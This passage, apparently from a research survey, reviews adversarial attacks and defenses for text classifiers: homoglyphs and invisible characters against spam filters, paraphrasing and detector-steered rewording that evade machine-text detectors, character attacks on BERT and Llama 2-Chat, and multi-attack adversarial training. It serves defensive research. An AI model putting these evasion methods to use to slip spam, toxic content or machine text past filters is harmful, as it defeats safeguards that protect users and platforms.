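| Attack | Undefended | Trained on two attacks | Fully trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (used in training) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters (used in training) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
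| Inserted space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Similar-looking symbol, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Word substitution | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
| Reordering with text-direction codes | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues call this generalization "class-bounded". On five unseen attacks that they place in the same class as letter insertion, the classifier came within 2.3 points of full training, but on homoglyphs, which work through character encoding, it fell 19.8 points short. Their explanation fits how tokenizers work. Insertions, deletions and swaps break a word into unusual Latin pieces, whereas homoglyphs produce tokens from other scripts that were absent from the training data. BERT's standard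 tokenizer also deletes most invisible formatting characters, so many of the invisible-character examples probably reached the network as near-copies of the original spam and taught it little about strange encodings. A public RoBERTa spam classifier, whose tokenizer keeps such characters, fell from 99.7% to 17.6% on the same attack.

The size of the gaps is a poor guide to how much protection carried over, though. The undefended classifier already caught at least 94% of the spam under all five same-class attacks, so those gaps could not have been large. Training on two attacks gave half the improvement of full training against inserted spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points) and two thirds against homoglyphs (38.4 of 58.2 points). By that measure, the unrelated training helped more against homoglyphs than against spaces, although a filter that misses a fifth of disguised spam is still weak. The 4.0-point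 gap on reordering may be noise, since the fully trained model was 4.1 points worse on invisible characters, an attack that both models had trained on.

All the altered messages in training were spam, so the classifier may have learned to label any mangled text as spam, regardless of content. This would raise its score on every attack in the table, including homoglyphs, without making it better at recognizing altered words. Testing it on legitimate messages with typos and homoglyphs would show whether this happened. The test for full training also reused altered messages made earlier. If the two-attack test did the same, a fresh search for attacks on the retrained model would probably find more failures.

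### Normalizing the text first

Text normalization converts the input to a standard form before classification, to undo character edits. A normalizer may lower-case the text, delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with their Latin counterparts and correct spelling. It needs no adversarial examples, and it works almost perfectly when each altered character has one obvious original. The ATIS requests, for example, are mostly in lower case, so lower-casing the capitalised test set would have restored nearly all of it.

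Messaging apps don't seem to do much to remove or normalize altered characters. Salman and colleagues sent altered messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, and the homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact. Mezo, the best of the three spam-filtering apps they tested, caught 89.6% of unaltered spam but only 41.2% of spam with homoglyphs and 42.6% of spam with invisible characters. The reordering attack is not a practical threat over SMS because the text-direction codes it relies on did not survive sending.

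Replacing look-alike letters requires a special table, because Unicode's standard normalization keeps Cyrillic and Latin letters distinct. The table can corrupt multilingual text, where a Cyrillic letter may belong to a Russian word. Deleting every invisible character can also damage Persian or Bangla text, because both languages use some of them in spelling.

Typos are harder to normalize, because the normalizer has to guess the intended word. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and translated the result. In French, the errors cut BLEU from 43.3 to 16.7, and spell-checking raised it to only 21.4. In German, spell-checking raised the score from 18.6 to 25.0, compared with 38.7 for clean text. In Czech, where one misspelling often has many possible corrections, spell-checking lowered the score from 12.3 to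 11.2.

Many researchers had come to believe that character attacks were easy to stop because of two stronger methods. One is a typo-corrector, a network trained to restore misspelt words. The other, robust encoding, groups words that typos could turn into one another and gives each group a single code, so the classifier receives the same input whichever version the attacker types. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack BERT protected by each defence, first under the five restrictions that earlier tests had placed on attackers, and then with one restriction lifted at a time.

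| Restriction lifted | Attack success against typo-corrector | Attack success against robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Keep each word's first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Keep each word's last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Edit no word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

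Robust encoding stopped almost all attacks that used only the permitted edits, but gave almost no protection once the attacker could use characters other than lower-case English letters. It handles only the edits its designers allowed for, much as the translation systems handled only the noise in their training data. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences from 92.4% to 83.9%, because it gives some words with different meanings the same code. The typo-corrector lowers it by about four points.

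Belinkov and Bisk found the same trade-off with a system that represented each word by the average of its letters' embeddings. Scrambling a word's letters could not affect this system, but it scored only 4.3 on keyboard typos and 34.3 on clean French text, where the system that tracked letter order scored 42.5.

Larger models are vulnerable too. A fast version of Charmer fooled Llama 2-Chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 95.5% of SST-2 sentences with an average of 2.55 edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than typo correction, partly because of their results from training on Charmer's edits.

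Some character edits produce another correctly spelt word, such as "form" for "from", so a spell-checker that looks at one word at a time will miss them. Normalization also doesn't protect against paraphrase or synonym attacks, since their words are already in standard form.

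## Evidence from detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a text. People who want to pass off generated text as their own have a reason to disguise it, so researchers routinely alter machine text in many ways, test detectors on it and retrain them on altered texts. These experiments cover combinations of training and attack that studies of sentiment and topic classifiers do not, such as training on paraphrases and testing on homoglyphs (look-alike characters).

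The findings apply only partly to sentiment or entailment classifiers, because their labels depend on what a text means, while a detector's label depends on who wrote it. A good paraphrase of a hostile film review is still hostile. But when a language model rewords a text, it changes the evidence of who wrote it, and if a person wrote the original, the correct label may change too.

### What a paraphrase does to a label of authorship

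Researchers disagree on how to label a human text that a machine has reworded. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, counted it as machine text. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, left such texts out because they considered the label uncertain. In both projects, all the altered training texts came from machine-written originals.

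This lets the detector do well by recognising signs of rewording, without getting better at recognising the original generator. Sentiment classifiers trained on paraphrases have no such shortcut, because their training rewords both positive and negative texts.

The usual test doesn't expose the shortcut, since it also alters only machine text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both classes. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Let S(H) be a detector's scores for unaltered human texts, S(H_a) its scores for human texts after an alteration a, and S(M_a) its scores for machine texts after the same alteration. The two versions of the test are then:

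one-sided AUC = AUC(S(H), S(M_a))

two-sided AUC = AUC(S(H_a), S(M_a))

The tests covered 162 combinations of detector and alteration, across nine detectors and two text collections. In 39 of them, the one-sided AUC, with only the machine text altered, was higher than on unaltered text, as if the alteration had made machine text easier to spot. None of these gains was significant in the two-sided test, which alters the human text as well. One of the nine detectors was RADAR, which Hu and colleagues had trained against a paraphraser. On one collection, its AUC rose from 0.921 on unaltered text to 0.956 when only the machine text was back-translated, but fell to 0.554 when the human text was back-translated too. At a threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts. Flagging them is not unreasonable, since a machine did choose their words,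 but it has little to do with who wrote the originals.

Shill and Nandi also measured how much paraphrasing weakens the evidence that a text is machine-written. They took 100 human and 100 machine texts, made five paraphrases of each, and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on how predictable a text is to a language model. The gap between the average scores of the two classes shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Paraphrasing removed most of the signal while presumably preserving the meaning. Sentiment labels are more robust to paraphrasing. Even among the SCPN paraphrases that fooled Iyyer and colleagues' classifier, most kept their original label.

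### Training on one alteration at a time

Macko and colleagues come closest to training detectors on each kind of altered text and testing them on every kind, including paraphrases, back-translations, word substitutions and homoglyphs. They used news texts in 11 languages, about 8,000 written by people and 66,000 by eight language models. They altered the texts with ten methods and dropped two dedicated paraphrasers after a quality check, partly because these English-only tools often changed the language of the text.

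For the retraining experiment, they fine-tuned multilingual pretrained models as detectors. They retrained each detector separately on back-translations, ChatGPT paraphrases, homoglyphs and word substitutions from an attack called DFTFooler, and once more on all eight remaining alterations together. Each retraining used equal numbers of original and altered machine texts. They duplicated human texts to balance the classes and retrained the undefended detectors with the same duplication, which makes the baseline fair. The table gives the one-sided AUC, averaged over the detectors. The last column covers a second homoglyph tool that also inserts invisible characters.

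| Added training texts | Unaltered | Back-translation, training system | Back-translation, other system | ChatGPT paraphrase | Word substitution | Homoglyphs | Homoglyphs, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Back-translations | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.822 | 0.832 |
| ChatGPT paraphrases | 0.931 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.907 | 0.818 | 0.855 |
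| Word substitutions | 0.932 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.920 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.927 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
| All eight alterations | 0.914 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Training a detector on one paraphraser gave small and inconsistent gains against others. Training on back-translations raised detection AUC by 0.032 against the translation system used in training and by 0.017, about half as much, against another. It had no effect against ChatGPT paraphrases. Training on ChatGPT paraphrases helped against one translation system and slightly hurt against the other.

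Neither kind of paraphrase training helped the detectors against DFTFooler, a word-substitution attack. AUC under this attack fell by 0.014 after back-translation training and by 0.010 after ChatGPT training, roughly as much as it fell on unaltered text. Back-translation training did give sentiment classifiers some protection, but the undefended detectors already had an AUC of 0.917 against DFTFooler, so there was little to gain.

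Detectors had much more room to improve against homoglyphs. Averaged over the languages, homoglyphs disguised 57% of machine texts from the better undefended detectors, compared with about 21% for back-translation and 10% for ChatGPT paraphrases. After either kind of paraphrase training, the AUC on the main homoglyph attack fell by about 0.04. That loss may not be real, because each cell gives only one averaged figure, which doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs, and training on ChatGPT paraphrases raised the AUC on the second homoglyph tool by 0.01. It is safer to conclude that paraphrase training gave no protection against homoglyphs, which fits the explanation that character edits cause problems by producing unfamiliar tokens.

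Macko and colleagues emphasise that training on one alteration can help against another. Their clearest example is DFTFooler, which only replaces words. Training on its output raised AUC on the two homoglyph attacks by 0.087 and 0.075. The detector may have learned a shortcut. DFTFooler's output contains odd words, and every odd text in the training data is labelled "machine", so a detector that learns to classify odd text as machine-written will also flag text with stray Cyrillic letters.

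The table supports this suspicion. After training on homoglyphs, the detectors reached 0.990 on homoglyph texts but only 0.927 on unaltered ones. If the training had only undone the damage from the attack, the two scores would be equal. The higher score on homoglyph texts suggests that the detectors used homoglyphs as evidence of a machine author. After training on ChatGPT paraphrases, the detectors likewise scored higher on ChatGPT paraphrases (0.959) than on unaltered text (0.931). These gains would probably shrink if the human texts in the test were altered too.

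### Attacks known in advance

Detectors can do much better when their builders know every attack. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used RAID, a benchmark of more than 10 million documents covering 11 language models, eight kinds of text and 11 attacks. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The teams had access to altered training texts and the code for every attack.

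Detectors were scored on the share of machine-written texts they caught while wrongly flagging 5% of human texts. The Leidos and Pangram teams tied for first place with 97.7%. Dugan and colleagues name homoglyphs, paraphrases and synonym swaps as the hardest attacks to defend against, even when the code is available. The table shows scores on those three attacks, including those of four detectors that had not trained on RAID's attacks.

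| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Synonym swap | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos (best version) | 99.3% | 92.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 91.6% | 96.2% | 91.9% |
| Zero-shot entry (one of two) | 57.1% | 50.6% | 53.5% | 3.0% |
| Binoculars | 79.0% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 65.6% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
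| Average of all entries and baselines | 69.5% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 49.2% |

These attacks stayed hard for the average entry, but the two winners lost at most eight points on any of the three. The average also includes several detectors that caught few machine texts even without an attack, so the average drops of about 9, 8 and 20 points are a better measure of the attacks' effect than the absolute scores.

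The winners had prepared for every attack in the test, so their results are evidence of protection against known attacks but don't measure transfer to new ones. The zero-shot entry used neither RAID's training data nor any preprocessing against the attacks. Its score dropped by a few points on paraphrases and synonyms and almost to zero on homoglyphs. Preparation therefore seems to matter most for character edits, though this detector was weak even without attacks.

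Leidos entered four versions of the same small RoBERTa-type model that differed only in how they weighted and divided the classes. Their scores on homoglyphs ranged from 86.1% to 97.3%, so a gap of several points between two methods can come from minor training choices. Part of the winners' success may also come from quirks of the benchmark, such as numbered steps that appeared in the machine-written recipes but not the human ones. When Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of these quirks, the score of a RoBERTa model they had trained fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

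RADAR, which was trained on paraphrases, lost nothing to synonym swaps and only six points to homoglyphs. Its paraphrase training may not explain the synonym result, because a detector can withstand both paraphrasing and synonym swaps without it. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2 text with no paraphraser, caught more paraphrased and synonym-swapped text than unaltered text.

### A detector trained against its own paraphraser

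RADAR uses the kind of online adversarial training that most paraphrase studies avoid because of its cost. Hu and colleagues had a language model continue the openings of 160,000 human-written web texts, which gave them a machine version of each. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrote the machine texts, and a third, the detector, tried to tell human from machine. The two took turns improving. The paraphraser's reward was the probability the detector gave to its output being human. The detector then trained on a human text x_h, a machine text x_m and the paraphrase x_p, with D(x) as its estimate that x is human:

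L = −log D(x_h) − λ · log(1 − D(x_m)) − λ · log(1 − D(x_p))

They set λ to 0.5, because every human text came with two machine texts, the original and its paraphrase.

Hu and colleagues tested on text from eight language models and four datasets. They also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, a paraphraser not used in training. The table gives average one-sided AUC.

| Detector | Unaltered | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
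|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank (word-probability statistic) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

RADAR was slightly worse than the best existing detectors on unaltered text and far better on text reworded by either of two paraphrasers. It did as well against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it had not seen in training, as on unaltered text, and better against the paraphraser it had trained with. The difference between the two paraphrasers depended on the kind of text. On essays by non-native speakers of English, RADAR's AUC was 0.932 against the training paraphraser and 0.763 against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on news articles it did better against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

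RADAR's advantage over OpenAI's detector looks like transfer to an independently built paraphraser, but some of it could come from a difference in training data. OpenAI's detector had trained on GPT-2 output, while each RADAR detector had trained on text from one of the eight language models in the test. The comparison did not include a RADAR detector trained without the paraphraser, which would have separated the two effects.

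### Paraphrases steered by another detector

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, tested RADAR on 2,000 machine-written and 2,000 human-written texts from a varied public collection. They used three attacks: plain paraphrasing by a Llama 3 model, repeated paraphrasing, and paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores towards wording it rates as human-written. The guiding detector can be the one under attack or a different one. The table compares RADAR with Fast-DetectGPT, which, unlike RADAR, was not trained on paraphrases.

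| Attack on machine text | RADAR: AUC | RADAR: share caught at 1% false positives | Fast-DetectGPT: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.767 | 12.4% | 0.666 |
| One paraphrase | 0.881 | 14.0% | 0.873 |
| Two rounds | 0.885 | 13.0% | 0.867 |
| Three rounds | 0.893 | 11.7% | 0.867 |
| Steered by RADAR | 0.723 | 3.1% | 0.452 |
| Steered by RoBERTa-large | 0.768 | 4.4% | 0.338 |
| Steered by RoBERTa-base | 0.826 | 8.0% | 0.480 |
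| Steered by MAGE | 0.807 | 7.4% | 0.301 |

Plain and repeated paraphrasing raised RADAR's AUC by 0.11 to 0.13. Adversarial training may not explain this gain, because Fast-DetectGPT, which is not adversarially trained, improved even more. Cheng and colleagues found that the plain paraphrases were more predictable to a language model than the machine originals or human text, probably because the paraphraser was a stronger model than many of those that wrote the originals. Any detector that relies on predictability can easily recognise such text.

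Steered paraphrases removed that advantage. RADAR's AUC was between 0.723 and 0.826, around or above its level with no attack, but the share of machine text it caught at a strict threshold, a more practical measure, fell from 12.4% to between 3.1% and 8.0%. RADAR still held up better than Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUC fell below 0.5 in every case. This is consistent with the idea that training against an adversarial paraphraser gives some lasting protection, although the two detectors also differ in many other ways.

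RADAR was trained against a paraphraser that also tried to evade detection, but a new search for evasive wording still beat it, much as new TextFooler attacks usually beat Yoo and Qi's hardened BERT. Paraphrases steered by another detector also got past RADAR, so an attacker doesn't need access to RADAR. The steered paraphrases were slightly lower in quality. GPT-4o compared each paraphrase with its original and rated plain paraphrases 4.75 out of 5 on average and steered ones about 4.5.

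### RADAR against other types of attack

Shill and Nandi tested RADAR alongside an ordinary RoBERTa detector trained without a paraphraser to recognise ChatGPT's answers. The table gives the share of altered machine texts from RAID that each detector identified, at a threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Synonym swap | Misspellings | Homoglyphs |
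|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, no paraphrase training | 23% | 19% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

The two rows are almost the same. RADAR's training against a paraphraser brought no visible benefit at this threshold against any of the four attacks, including paraphrases from DIPPER, a public paraphrasing model. The detectors were trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and both start from a low level. Still, the similarity suggests that their tolerance of synonyms comes from being trained classifiers. Detectors that rely on word probabilities declined much more under synonym swaps. Binoculars, for instance, dropped from 74% to 30%.

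When homoglyphs were added only to the machine-written texts, RADAR's AUC (the one-sided AUC) rose from 0.87 to 0.91, but the share of those texts it caught fell to zero. This can happen if the altered texts cluster at a score above most human texts but below the top 1% of them. When Shill and Nandi added homoglyphs to the human texts as well, RADAR's AUC was 0.57. Reporting only the one-sided AUC would have made this look like successful transfer from paraphrases to character edits.

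### How much an ordinary detector already withstands

Paraphrase training can add little if detectors already cope with paraphrases without it. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) examined a detector without paraphrase training, a RoBERTa classifier trained on a public collection of human and machine texts. They had the language model Mistral-7B rewrite machine texts three times, instructing it to make them sound more human.

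The paper's main claim is that the rewritten texts became easier to detect, but its figures support a different conclusion, that three rounds of paraphrasing barely helped the texts evade detection. The detector's average confidence that they were machine-written fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491, and 5% of them escaped detection, whereas none had before. The rewriting did push the texts further from human writing on one measure, the share of a text's verbs that are distinct, which rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while human texts averaged 0.57.

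Even that needs a qualification, because at its default threshold the detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-made. A detector with that bias will catch most formal paraphrases too. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine text. Creanga and Dinu also report a perfect AUC on scientific abstracts, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, because a perfect AUC means that some threshold separates the two classes completely.

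Other rewordings were about as ineffective at evading detection as Mistral's. Translation through French and German and back into English let 2% of texts escape, and automatic simplification let 6% escape. A search for damaging word substitutions found no useful change in 49 of 50 texts. Homoglyphs, characters that look like the originals, were far more effective. Replacing 5% of the characters with them let 13% of texts through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Further replacements made almost no difference.

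Standard Unicode normalisation left the 41% unchanged, but a table that mapped look-alike characters to Latin letters before tokenization cut it to 2%. Shill and Nandi had similar success on RAID with a table of 47 pairs, which restored detection of homoglyph texts to 86–104% of its level on unaltered texts, depending on the detector. Unicode's full list of confusable characters, which has nearly 40 times as many entries, corrected more of the substituted characters but did not improve detection further, and it made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human texts.

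## Training on several attack types, or on generators fitted to real attacks

If training on one kind of change mostly protects against that kind, the obvious remedy is to train on several. In published tests, classifiers trained on a mixture of attacks usually resist attack better than those trained on a single one. This could be for any of three reasons: a mixture tends to contain more altered texts, its texts are more varied, and it often includes the kind of change that the test attack makes. Only the variety would give much hope of protection against a new kind of attack.

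To separate the three, an experiment has to hold the amount of altered text constant and leave the test attack's type out of training. The union regime in the Bangla grid and the fully trained spam filter don't meet the second condition, since both were tested on attacks from families in their training data.

### Average and worst case over attack types

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two objectives for training on several attack types at once. They worked on images, but the definitions also fit text. They are the average and worst-case losses from paraphrase training, taken over attack types. Let there be n attack types, and let A_i(x) be the altered version of text x that attack type i finds. The two objectives are then:

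L_avg = (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(A_i(x), y)

L_max = max_i ℓ(A_i(x), y)

As with paraphrases, a good average can hide a weakness. Suppose that classifier C makes errors on 10% of texts under paraphrase, 10% under word substitution and 70% under character edits, while classifier D makes errors on 40% under each. C has the better average error rate, 30% against 40%. But an attacker who can choose the attack type for each text can cause errors on at least 70% of texts with C, and on between 40% and 100% with D, depending on how often the three attacks succeed on the same texts. In image experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found that different attacks mostly succeeded on the same inputs.

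The worst-case objective targets this attacker directly, but with text in particular, picking the worst attack type for each text can add mislabelled examples to the training data. The altered text with the highest loss may be one whose true label has changed, such as a review in which "charming" has become "dark".

Both objectives require an attack of every type on every training text, so the computation, already heavy for a single word-substitution search, grows in proportion to the number of types. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they use one type at a time, chosen either at random or with a preference for the types the model handles worst. Neither objective has a term for attacks outside the list, so any protection against those is a by-product.

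### The cost of covering several types in image classification

Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers against pairs of attack types on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first type adds noise that changes every pixel slightly. The second, sparse noise, limits the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. The third rotates and shifts the image. The table gives accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two types for each image.

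| Training | Slight noise or sparse noise | Slight noise or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slight noise only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both types, average | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both types, worst case | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both types beat training on either one, and the choice of objective hardly mattered. But classifiers trained on one type did better against that type, reaching 71.0% against slight noise and 66.2% against sparse noise. Without any trade-off, a single classifier could have reached 66.2% against the pair, but the best one fell five points short. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best classifier for slight noise and rotation reached 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4% without a trade-off. Against three kinds of noise on the same digits, accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the classifiers had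 learned to mask the gradients that the training attacks relied on.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, in a simple artificial task, robustness to one kind of noise can require giving up robustness to another. In this task, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. Slight noise on every feature can reverse all the weak ones but cannot flip the strong one. Noise concentrated on a few features can flip the strong one but barely changes the sum of the weak ones. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and its error averaged over the two kinds of noise cannot be below 50%, which is the error it would have if it always gave the same answer.

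A text classifier can become more robust to one type of attack without becoming more vulnerable to another. In an experiment on airline requests by Sengupta and colleagues, training on misspellings helped against synonyms.

A classifier that withstands each type of attack separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined weaker versions of slight noise and rotation, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining the two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only three points. Someone attacking a text classifier could similarly paraphrase a sentence and then misspell a word in it.

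Later work on images has mostly looked for cheaper ways to add attack types. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, considered a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. Fine-tuning on each new attack weakened the model against earlier ones. They proved an upper bound on the difference in loss between two attacks:

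difference in loss ≤ M · (average shift under attack 1 + average shift under attack 2) + D

A shift is the furthest an attack can move the classifier's raw class scores on an input. M depends on how quickly the loss can change with those scores, and D is an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound suggests adding a penalty on the shift, which resembles the consistency penalty used with paraphrases. With this penalty, accuracy against the worst of three attacks rose by 5.48%. But the bound also contains the shift under the new attack, which a defender cannot measure in advance. Penalising the shift under known attacks directly reduces only one of the two shifts.

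*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) comes closer to a test of transfer because it trains detectors of manipulated images on two attacks and tests them on the one left out. It concludes that a wider range of training attacks helps against unseen ones, but that the benefit depends heavily on how well the training data match the test data. Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, both use the model's gradients to compute pixel noise, so a detector tested on one of them has still been trained on a similar attack.

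### Five attacks on a toxicity classifier

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of comparison for text. Its attack, ToxicTrap, alters a toxic message until a classifier labels it benign. The attack can insert, delete or swap letters, replace them with lookalike characters (homoglyphs), or replace a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It ranks the words by deleting each one or by replacing it with a marker for unknown words.

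The Amazon researchers trained BERT to classify tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. They adversarially trained some copies on examples from ToxicTrap itself, and another on examples from five other attacks: A2T, TextFooler, PWWS, and two that edit characters, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. All five were adapted to make the classifier choose the benign label. The researchers then ran ToxicTrap anew against each classifier. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

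| Training | ToxicTrap success rate | Macro F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.5–72.2% | 0.730 |
| ToxicTrap, ranking by deletion | 22.0% | 0.740 |
| ToxicTrap, ranking by unknown-word marker | 11.2% | 0.738 |
| Five other attacks | 6.1–8.3% | 0.685 |

The ranges cover the two ways of ranking words in the test. Training on the mixture protected better against ToxicTrap than training on ToxicTrap itself, which looks like strong transfer. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share underlying patterns with the attacks in the mixture.

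A2T draws on the same 20 neighbours in the same embedding space as ToxicTrap. TextBugger inserts, deletes and swaps letters and substitutes similar-looking characters. Every operation in the supposedly unseen attack was therefore already in the training data, and only their combination and the search were new.

The amount of data differed as well. For each attack, the training procedure adds altered texts up to a fixed share of the dataset, so training on five attacks can add up to five times as many texts as training on one. Bespalov and colleagues attribute the lower F1 score to the larger number of adversarial examples. Training a classifier on five times as many ToxicTrap examples would have tested whether the amount alone could explain the result.

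The classifier may also have taken the same shortcut as the spam filter and learned to call any odd text toxic, since all the altered tweets in training were toxic. The average recall over the three classes fell from 0.710 to 0.641 after training on the mixture. This drop is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it, because only 145 test tweets were hateful and errors on that small class weigh heavily in the average.

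So this experiment rules out none of the three explanations, but it does show that a defender who anticipates an attack's components need not anticipate exactly how they are combined. Bespalov and colleagues report the mixture's results only for the tweets. On a much larger set of Wikipedia comments, training on ToxicTrap alone reduced ToxicTrap's success rate from about 99% to 60.3% for a classifier with two labels and to 71.7% for one with several.

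### Paraphrases combined with synonyms

*MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combined paraphrases with word substitutions. The method parses each sentence into phrases and has a paraphrase model reword one phrase at a time, for example changing "This movie make me feel good" to "This film make me feel good". It drops any paraphrased sentence that a language model scores as less fluent than the original, then replaces 35% of the words in the remaining sentences with random synonyms from WordNet.

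During each pass over the data, a randomly chosen variant takes the place of the original text. Training also adds a small amount of noise δ to the word embeddings, chosen to raise the loss. For an original x and its variant x', the method minimises:

max over δ of [ℓ(x' + δ, y) + λ · G(x, x')]

G is half the squared distance between the network's last-layer representations of the two texts, and λ is 1. This penalty is similar to the one Formento and colleagues used for word substitutions, but it compares each variant with its own original instead of comparing whole distributions.

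Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT and four older kinds of network with three word-substitution attacks, PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. For BERT on IMDB, training on the mixture cut PWWS's success rate from 44.6% to 11.7%, TextFooler's from 56.3% to 6.8% and BERT-Attack's from 87.4% to 24.5%. The researchers left sentence-level attacks to future work, so they did not test the models against the type of attack that half of the mixture resembles.

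They also trained classifiers on parts of the mixture. The attack in this comparison was apparently PWWS, since most of the figures for the full method match the main PWWS results. The table gives success rates against BERT, and its undefended row comes from those main results.

| Training | IMDB | News topics | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 44.6% | 33.9% | 29.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 40.3% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
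| Synonyms only | 18.6% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Synonyms and noise | 18.2% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Paraphrases, synonyms and noise | 17.0% | 12.9% | 10.2% |

Training on paraphrases alone lowered the attack success rate in all ten combinations of network and dataset, by 9 points on average. This adds to the evidence from back-translation that paraphrase training gives modest protection against word substitution. But training on synonyms alone lowered the rate by 32 points on average.

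Adding paraphrases to the synonyms and noise made little difference. In nine of the ten combinations, the attack success rate changed by less than three points. The exception is a convolutional network on IMDB, where the rate apparently fell from 12.9% to 0.1%, but the main results give 6.7% for the same defended network.

Each version of the training probably used about the same number of texts per pass, because a variant replaces the original text. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, and the best explanation is that some versions included the test attack's own type. PWWS and the training both take synonyms from WordNet, but the gains against TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which use other sources, show that the benefit extends to other word lists, at least when the attack still substitutes words.

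Zhang and colleagues define accuracy under attack and success rate so that the two should add up to 100% on the same adversarial examples, but for BERT on news topics under PWWS they add up to 102.1%. The significance tests compare ten samples of test texts, not ten training runs, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

### Generators fitted to human attacks

The attacks discussed so far came from programs. People may rewrite far more of a text than these programs do, and they learn from each other's successes. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether a generator trained on a collection of human attacks could protect a classifier from later human attacks.

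Sinha and colleagues used ANLI, a set of entailment pairs collected in three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers read a passage and wrote statements intended to make a model misjudge whether the passage entails them, contradicts them or does neither. The target model was BERT-large in the first round and RoBERTa in the later ones. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-large on ordinary entailment pairs and the 16,946 human attacks from the first round, then trained it further on attacks from several generators.

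The researchers built two of the generators themselves. The direct imitator is a T5 language model that learns to write a statement from a passage and a label. The steered generator adds a small classifier that nudges each word towards the intended label. This second generator tends to recombine phrases from human attacks. From statements about the population of Nassau County and a resort called Crystal Mountain, it made "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

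The table shows accuracy on the human attacks in each round. All rows except the first add generated examples, with separate rows for examples generated from the first round's human attacks and examples based on ordinary pairs.

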